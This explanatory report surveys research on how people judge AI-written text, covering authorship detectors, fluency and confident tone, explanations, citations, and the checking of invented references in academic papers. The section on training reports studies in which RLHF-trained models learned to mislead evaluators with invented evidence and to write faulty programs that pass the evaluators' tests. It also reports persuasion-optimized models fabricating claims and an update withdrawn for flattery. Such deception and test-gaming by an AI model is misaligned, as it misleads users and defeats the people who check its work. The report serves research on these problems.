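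Grover is long obsolete, and detectors have since become much better at recognizing AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, had four models write counterparts to 1,992 human passages, following their substance but not their wording. The detector Pangram's AUROC for ranking AI passages above human ones was at least 0.997 for every model and genre. The two versions made broadly similar points, so what the passages claimed can't have contributed much to this success.

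A more accurate authorship detector doesn't help a reader who already knows that a text came from a chatbot. A perfect detector flags all of a chatbot's answers, right and wrong, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1. For instance, a detector rated all 30 papers that Bhattacharyya and colleagues generated with ChatGPT as 100% AI, so its score could not separate correct references from invented ones.

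### AI authorship as a warning sign

A flag might still be informative when the reader doesn't know who wrote a text, if AI-written texts contain more errors than human ones. In its response to AI-written submissions for 2026, the machine learning conference ICLR warns that extensive or careless use of language models often leads to false claims and invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that papers with more AI-styled writing contain more references to works that don't exist.

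AI authorship can be clearly linked to problems across thousands of papers and still be a poor guide to whether any one paper has them. Suppose that 5% of AI-written papers and 2% of other papers contain an invented reference, and that a detector always identifies which papers are AI-written. AI-written papers are then two and a half times as likely to contain an invented reference, but 95% of the papers the detector flags don't contain one. The detector may also miss many of the papers that do. GPTZero, which found invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS, told Fortune (2026) that only around half of the affected papers looked AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted.

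AI style is also associated with things other than carelessness. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate that authors used AI in 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere. Many authors in the second group may have wanted help only with their English. A detector can't measure whether an author checked the result, which is the issue in ICLR's warning about careless use.

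ICLR uses detectors to pick out papers for its area chairs to examine, and the organizers act only if a chair finds concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. This is a reasonable use of a weak signal, because the flags are used only to choose which papers the chairs examine first.

NeurIPS went further in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. It rejected 178 of 969 submissions outright, mainly because of their Pangram scores, though for many it also considered the authors' declarations or other submissions. As a control, the organizers had run Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and it flagged fewer than half of the windows in each one. They rejected the 178 submissions for breaking a rule that people must write the text. The organizers justified the rule by saying that AI-written submissions shift the work of verification onto reviewers.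 A detector suits a rule about authorship, but they did not establish that any of the rejected papers contained errors, so the rejections are not evidence of how accurate the papers were.

Any value a flag has as a warning declines as AI use spreads. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 19% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing in 2023 and 89% in December 2025. They based the estimates on words that became more common after ChatGPT appeared. For example, "these" occurred in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the earlier trend. The excess shows that many authors used AI, but not which ones, because most abstracts containing "these" would probably have contained it anyway.

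With the invented error rates from above, the effect on a flag is easy to work out:

| Share of papers written with AI | Risk of an invented reference in any paper | Risk in a flagged paper | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 5% | 2.0 |
| 89% | 4.7% | 5% | 1.1 |

The ratio here compares papers that have an invented reference with papers that don't. When most papers are AI-written, a flagged paper is close to an average one. The absence of a flag is then more informative, because it lowers the risk of an invented reference from 4.7% to 2%, but only one paper in nine is unflagged. The 89% includes light editing, so a detector that flagged only wholly generated papers would flag fewer and might stay useful for longer. But in another NeurIPS track, the share of papers with at least half their windows flagged rose from 6% in 2025 to 44% in 2026.

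### What readers do with a suspicion

Readers without a detector often have to guess whether AI wrote a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed people with machine learning expertise three kinds of abstract: originals from before ChatGPT, versions that a small model had edited, and versions that it had written from the full paper. The 33 participants asked to identify the kind were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what they would get by chance. They recognized only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts, and one participant credited a fully generated abstract to "a well educated researcher".

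Participants' trust in the abstracts did not vary significantly with their beliefs about AI involvement, although the study's summary says those beliefs significantly shaped evaluations. Abstracts they took for human work scored reliably above neutral for being engaging and concise, while those they took for AI work did not. Akpinar and colleagues point out that liking an abstract may have led readers to attribute it to a person. A second group, which learned who had written each abstract, rated all three kinds above neutral for trust.

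Admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues guessed better, with an AUROC of 0.70 measured against GPTZero's verdicts. They also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected AI had written. After adjustment for the applicant's background and an automated measure of essay quality, each one-point increase in suspicion was associated with a rating about 0.1 points lower, both on six-point scales. Whether AI had written the essay made no measurable difference to the rating. An applicant whose style officers associate with AI may therefore lose as many points as one who used it.

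Experiments with labels support this, though not always. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of authorship labels on how 254 people rated very short stories. Readers may not notice AI involvement without a label. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), AI changes to posts had no significant effect on trust when readers weren't told of them.

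*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports the experiments closest to the question of accuracy, with 4,976 American and British participants. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. So the label made readers more skeptical without helping them tell true headlines from false ones. Its effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label, and arose because participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

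## Fluency, length and confident tone

Chatbot users already know an AI wrote the answer, so the quickest thing left to judge is how it reads. Current models nearly always write fluently, usually explain their answers and often sound sure of them. In experiments, longer explanations and more certain wording made readers more confident in an answer but did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

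### How ease of reading becomes a judgement of truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. People notice this ease but not always its cause, so they can mistake it for a sign that a statement is true.

In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave students three lists of 60 plausible statements, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate how sure they were that each was true, on a scale from 1 to 7. Twenty statements, some true and some false, appeared on all three lists. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of statements that students saw only once stayed about the same. The increase was small, but the students had received no new evidence. Repetition makes a statement more familiar as well as easier to read, so in 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied only how legible the text was. They showed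 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read, and people judged the easy ones true slightly more often.

Polished writing by a person may be weak evidence that they know the subject or took care, because polish, like knowledge and care, takes effort. A language model can produce a polished sentence whether or not the date in it is correct, so polish is even weaker evidence in its output.

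*Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fluency illusion" for polished AI text that seems more authoritative than its content justifies. In the study, 21 Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes rated their satisfaction with the AI advice they had used at 8.1 out of 10. Seven physicians then scored answers from four models and found the models good at explaining facts and lifestyle but consistently weaker on medication. The study illustrates the problem but does not measure it, because the sample is small and the two groups judged different answers.

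### How well readers can judge an answer from its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, and the small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not the model's confidence, which the researchers computed from its token probabilities.

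The first 122 participants read explanations in the models' default style. The last column of the table comes from a later part of the study, in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
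| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |

With the default explanations, readers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance, while the models' own probabilities did much better. Those probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the text conveyed very little of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration was poor mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

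Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at this. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

The questions were hard, most participants had no expertise, and those who judged the trivia answers were told not to look anything up. Experts might do much better. But people often ask a chatbot about subjects they don't know well, and these results suggest that an explanation alone does little to help them judge whether an answer is correct.

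### Longer explanations and matched wording

The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in stated certainty and length. The researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. The models wrote long explanations by default (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and short ones when told to use as few words as possible (24 to 34 words). For a third version, the researchers removed the reasons and left only the answer and the statement of certainty (about nine words).

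Readers were more confident when the model's wording expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of certainty, which is no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. They cite a similar result that people find longer peer reviews more persuasive, even if the content is the same.

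The explanations may have helped so little partly because the models could give reasons for whatever tone they were told to adopt. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound sure, it cited the conservation of momentum. When told to sound unsure and be brief, it cited the same law as a reason the velocities might differ, and finished by naming another option as correct.

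Since the tone was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, the two sometimes matched by chance. The researchers reanalyzed only those cases. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" ones between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ones above that. In these cases readers were considerably better at judging the answers, as the table shows.

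These figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for default explanations. No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. Better judgement of the model also didn't make participants' own answers more accurate, since they had nothing to replace an answer they doubted. A reader who can look things up would benefit more, because the wording would show which answers to look up first.

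### Reasons that support right and wrong answers alike

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect people's decisions. In the study, 308 Americans answered two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta gave them a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations, one per question, so Theta was wrong half the time. Participants weren't told this. ChatGPT had written the explanations for both the right and the wrong answers.

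Without sources, participants rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 out of 7 and for wrong answers at 5.51. A participant who agrees with Theta in effect passes its answer, so the study also yields likelihood ratios:

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
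| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 1.04 |

The ratios are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly without help, which made the wrong answers more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative. An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources and didn't open them. But participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

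More agreement can help readers when the model is usually right. At the agreement rates in the table, readers of a model that is right nine times out of ten would get 63% of questions right without explanations and 72% with them. With Theta, which was right half the time, the gain is only 3 points. Explanations may therefore improve results on average while making the remaining errors harder to catch.

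Many chatbots now also show the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, or a summary of it. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic questions in the style of the American law school admission test, with an AI assistant that got five right. One group saw only the assistant's answer, and another also saw a summary of its reasoning. The third group saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer.

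| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved (of 10) | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Questions participants thought they had solved | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The summary raised trust slightly but didn't help people solve more questions. The group with the full reasoning did worse, but they also had to click a button to see the answer, and they used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups used GPT-5, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the lower score.

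Participants in all three groups overestimated their results. Those who found the exchange more interesting and exciting overestimated more, and once the analysis controlled for this, trust no longer made a clear difference. Fernandes and colleagues think that people mistook a smooth, pleasant exchange for good performance, which would fit research on processing fluency. That is plausible, but they measured enjoyment with a questionnaire after the task, so the correlation doesn't show what caused what.

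### Confident wording and overlooked errors

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each saw a picture with a short scenario, along with a model's moral verdict and reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, with words like "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version, "likely" in the neutral one and "definitely" in the confident one.

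Participants reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. These percentages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Average trust in the model, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 2.6 for hedged explanations and 2.7 for the other two, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wording had a much stronger effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where the model said outright whether it was sure of its answer and most readers had no view of their own. In the moral scenarios, a few words in the reasoning set the tone, and readers could compare the verdict with their own. Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82).

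The kind of error affected whether participants noticed it more than the tone did. They reported an error in 16% of sound explanations, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. If an explanation passes when the reader reports no error, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 2.7 for contradictions, 2.5 for invented details and only 1.4 for missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unedited explanations from six models. Participants who overlooked an error rated their trust in the model at 3.1, about the same as those who read sound reasoning (3.2), while those who noticed an error rated it at 2.0.

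### Why training can make a model more convincing than correct

Part of the explanation is how developers train models after pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters often have little time and can't check everything. If they prefer answers that look right, training favors those answers whether or not they are right. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may be why the explanations they tested were so convincing, since people tend to prefer long and detailed ones.

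Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects people's judgement. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to test and judge each one. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

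RLHF barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved their output more often, by 6 or 9 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points on the programs. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators took for correct rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

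The trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests each on average, so Wen and colleagues used passing the two simplest tests available as a stand-in for human approval and rewarded programs that did so. The model then wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. These programs were also harder to read, so a model can become more convincing without writing more clearly.

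The models were small and from 2023, and evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But newer work shows that the problem can still arise. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* describes a 2026 experiment that rewarded two small Qwen3 models only for how far they changed the belief of a "receiver", apparently a simulated one. With a stubborn receiver, the larger model's average effect on belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86, and the number of claims it fabricated more than doubled. This is a harsher test than RLHF, which also rewards other qualities in an answer.

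Training on preferences doesn't always have this effect. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training on persuasive examples increased a model's influence on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A later stage of preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, added nothing. The result probably depends largely on what the preferred answers have in common.

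In Anthropic's preference data, people were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to an analysis by Sharma and colleagues cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

Steyvers and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that confident explanations have a second cause unrelated to raters. Once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that fits that answer. The model may therefore argue firmly for its answer even when another was almost as probable.

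### Automatic graders

Developers increasingly use models in place of human raters, which is cheaper but doesn't remove the bias towards style. A reward model, for example, is an automatic grader that learns from human ratings. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a reward model learned from users' votes on a question-and-answer website, and a language model trained against it learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

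General-purpose chatbots used as graders can have the same bias. In a 2023 paper, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Stronger graders may be much harder to fool, at least with a trick this simple.

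Automatic graders, like people, have trouble noticing missing steps. Park, Deng and colleagues gave six models the same flawed explanations that their participants had read. The models detected 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the missing steps. The results depended heavily on the prompt. A model caught 31% of the missing steps when asked generally to find errors, and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error, with no increase in false alarms. When asked specifically about missing steps, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations. The researchers did not test whether a confident tone misleads models as well.

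### When hedging and clear prose are useful

The reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that hedging helps readers when it reflects real uncertainty. Some evidence suggests that the hedges models write without being told to reflect it to a degree. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared reasoning that led to right and wrong answers, controlling for length. On one of two sets of tasks, words expressing doubt were more frequent when the answer was wrong. On the other, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. These hedges were in the reasoning, which a chatbot may hide or shorten, so readers may not see them.

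Text can be useful even when it is hard to read, though the difficulty doesn't make it more reliable. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that training on reasoning from the model R1 improved other models most, although people rated that reasoning the hardest to understand. Algorithmically generated reasoning that was correct and easy to follow improved the models least.

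Clear prose helps human readers mainly by making errors easier to find. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how they had recognized hallucinations. Of those who had noticed any, more than half mentioned poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. The survey couldn't count hallucinations that nobody noticed, but it suggests that people look for contradictions.

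In Kim and colleagues' study, three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. The three questions may have differed from the others in other ways, but several participants wrote that they had noticed the mismatch in the population figures, which they could do because the explanation was short and gave both numbers plainly.

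## References as a reason for trust, and how to check that they exist

References should help a reader more than a polished explanation does, because they point to something outside the text. In experiments, though, people trusted AI answers with references slightly more even when some of the links didn't work, and they seldom checked the links. Using software to check whether a paper's references exist costs a few cents. This catches many invented references, but it also flags some real ones and misses some fakes that closely resemble real works.

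### How references affect trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 Americans rate answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Everyone read answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. The trust score, from 1 to 7, averaged five ratings, including accuracy and completeness. People who saw the answers with clickable links trusted them 0.09 points more than people who saw the same text without references. In some of the answers with links, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which lowered trust by only 0.02 points, a difference that could be chance.

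Two of the nine answers contained errors that Google's model had made itself. One of these, on government policy to fight inflation, listed tax cuts and higher spending, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links clearly raised trust in only three answers, including this one, even though the mistake was evident from the source's title.

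Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared as a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got the top search results for the answer, while others got addresses the software had picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

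Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, trust was 0.39 points higher with valid citations than with none. With random citations, it was 0.27 points lower than with valid ones, but still slightly higher than with none.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether bad references lower trust, and their designs could explain why. Li and Aral spoiled only one link per answer, so a participant who opened a link may well have opened a good one, whereas Ding and colleagues replaced every citation with an unrelated one. Ding's participants also chose their own questions, so they may have cared more about the answers or recognized an odd address sooner.

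But the lower trust in answers with random citations may have little to do with people noticing that the citations were random. Valid and random citations looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them, and participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 10%. For those answers alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, checking would have had to lower each one's rating by almost three points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the people in the two groups. The analysis makes such a difference look more certain than it is, because it treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

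Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but doubt may have led them to check in the first place.

Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting, which some AI products use to show how certain a statement is. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. The colors therefore reflected outside evidence, not the model's own confidence. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and Li and Aral conclude that it does so whether it signals high or low confidence. The experiment can't show this for high confidence, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colors. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the version with both colors hardly changed trust. A useful warning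 should lower trust in claims with conflicting evidence.

### How an existence check works

A reference existence check looks up a cited work to see whether it exists and has the stated title and authors. It does not check whether the work supports the claim. İlter (2026) ran such a check on 9,281 references and describes each step in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

The software first splits an entry into its title, authors, journal or conference, year and any identifier. Two common identifiers are the DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for a work, and the number that arXiv gives each preprint.

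It then looks up the identifier and compares the title on record with the cited one, because a working link can lead to the wrong paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 invented references that GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. About three in ten had an identifier or link that belonged to an unrelated paper. A reviewer who followed one would have seen a real article and might have stopped checking.

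If an entry has no identifier, or the identifier doesn't confirm it, the software searches for the work in several indexes of scholarly literature, such as Crossref and OpenAlex, since none of them covers everything. Titles often differ in small ways, so the software calculates how similar they are:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other ÷ characters in the longer title)

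İlter counted a title similarity of 85% or more as a match and 50–85% as a partial match. But replacing "breast" with "kidney" in a 60-character title takes only six edits, so the titles are 90% similar even though the papers are about different cancers. İlter therefore also required every longer word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record. A check should also compare author names separately, because an invented reference can have a real title.

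A person then searches publishers' sites and the wider web for any reference that still has no clear match. The indexes often lack theses, reports and workshop papers, so a work's absence from them doesn't prove that it is fake. A tool should also distinguish works it searched for and didn't find from works it couldn't search for, for example because an index didn't respond.

### How many invented references reach print

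GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers it scanned, and its staff confirmed each one by hand. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari judged that 66 of the references were complete inventions and that 27 mixed real and false details. Some should have been easy to notice, such as one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and another that credited "John Smith and Jane Doe".

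In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) scanned accepted papers from four conferences with their own tool, RefChecker, which searches several indexes and then the web. They counted only references that cite a work that doesn't exist or give a substantially wrong author list, and ignored slips such as a wrong year. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references. Scanning one conference cost about $0.04 a paper. At that price, checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost less than $900.

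The rate found with RefChecker for NeurIPS is about five times GPTZero's, even though GPTZero counted any paper with at least one invented reference. GPTZero may have missed many invented references, or RefChecker may have counted some real ones as fake.

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of false alarms by not labeling individual references at all. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). Some titles had no match in the indexes even before ChatGPT, because of software errors and gaps in coverage. This share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline:

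hallucinated share = share without a match now − share without a match before ChatGPT

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

That number is less exact than it looks, because it is a projection that assumes other causes of missing matches didn't become more common. It may also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors would have counted as a match.

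They estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators, who decide what it accepts but don't systematically audit reference lists. To see whether journals did better, they compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. *GhostCite* (2026) makes this less surprising. It surveyed 97 researchers, and 76.7% of the reviewers among them said they don't check references thoroughly.

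ACL, a leading conference on language technology, began to enforce the rule in 2026. Reviewers first found nonexistent references in many submissions, which the conference rejected. The organizers then ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers and had experts review every flag. More than 100 of these papers cited works that don't exist. The organizers rejected them all, whether a person or a model had made up the reference, even though some authors might already have booked their travel. According to a later update, these papers can be resubmitted only through the normal process.

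### Real references flagged and invented ones missed

In January 2026, the first version of İlter's paper reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing work. A reader then asked how this figure fitted the paper's breakdown of the errors, and İlter rechecked the data. The November version puts the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012.

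The original software read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words can disappear. When the space after a DOI was lost, it read the DOI and the text that followed as one identifier, which didn't exist. It also treated fragments of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 references it labeled as phantoms was among the 13 fabrications.

For the new version, İlter read the references from the authors' source files, which removes most of these errors. The automatic lookup then marked only 49 references as possible fakes, of which 5 were fabricated. It counted the other 8 fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. The lookup marked 38% of the fakes and about 0.5% of the real references, so being marked multiplied the odds that a reference was fake by almost 80. Nine in ten marked references were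 still real because fakes were so rare.

İlter calls nine of the fakes chimeric references, because they combine parts of real works with invented details. One cited Self-Refine, a real paper, under its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reader who looked up the number would find the real paper and might take that as confirmation. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, mainly because searching for the altered titles often didn't find the real work. İlter identified the other seven by reading the entries.

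The true number may be higher than 13, because İlter reviewed only the entries that the lookup had not confirmed, and the lookup confirmed a reference when its title matched. A fake with a real title and false authors would have gone unnoticed. İlter also prepared the verdicts with help from Claude, and no second person checked them independently.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, such as false titles, mismatched authors or wrong DOIs. A reference passes if the tool doesn't flag it.

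| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 16 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 8.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 5.0 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 0.9 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.6 |

A pass from RefChecker was good evidence that a reference was sound, although the ratio of 16 rests on a single missed problem and could easily be much lower or higher. A flag was much weaker evidence, and even from the best of the five tools it only about doubled the odds of a problem. In a batch of 1,000 references with one or two fakes, a tool that flags half of the sound ones would produce around 500 false alarms. Russinovich and colleagues' estimate of one in twenty papers therefore depends on how well their stricter definition and web searches removed false alarms.

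These results are much worse than İlter's, in which the lookup marked only 0.5% of real references as possible fakes. One likely reason is that several of the tools had to extract references from PDFs.

Asking a chatbot whether a reference exists is no safer. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, the older OpenAI model GPT-5.2 detected many fakes but also misclassified nearly half of the legitimate references as hallucinated.

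The number of flagged references in a paper can help show whether any are fake. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, and they checked these by hand. They found hallucinated references in 5% of papers with one flag, 14% with two, 41% with three and 61% with four. This makes sense because a parsing error usually affects one entry, while an author who copies references from a chatbot may pick up several fakes. But 199 of the 295 papers with a confirmed fake had only one or two flags, so a conference that checked only papers with three or more would miss two-thirds of them.

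*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, checked suspicious references manually and found that most had ordinary errors or were valid variants. It confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers.

Invented references could also become harder to expose as they spread. When one paper cites a nonexistent work, Google Scholar may create an entry for it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar listed several papers citing the same title, so their method would miss a fake that other authors had copied. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fakes to an earlier preprint whose authors later removed it. The model may have learned the fake from that preprint. A reader can confirm that a work exists by opening it, or its page at the publisher, and checking that the title and authors match the reference.

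### Whether one invented reference discredits a paper

Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the NeurIPS board responded to GPTZero's findings by saying that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate the content of the papers. For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference.

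In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica describes a friend who had a model reformat a list of correct references just before a deadline. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors, alongside some well-known researchers. Sakai and colleagues point out that errors can also come from Google Scholar and reference managers, which contain faulty entries that authors copy in good faith. One paper in İlter's sample credited an article in Nature to "Jo, A.", apparently a garbled version of the illustrator's name. According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, 41.5% of researchers in the GhostCite survey said they copied formatted references without checking them.

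But invented references tend to occur alongside other problems. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Since moderators don't systematically check references, they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons. In İlter's sample of 50 papers, two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references. One of them also had the most wrong identifiers in the sample, and the other had the most partial matches.

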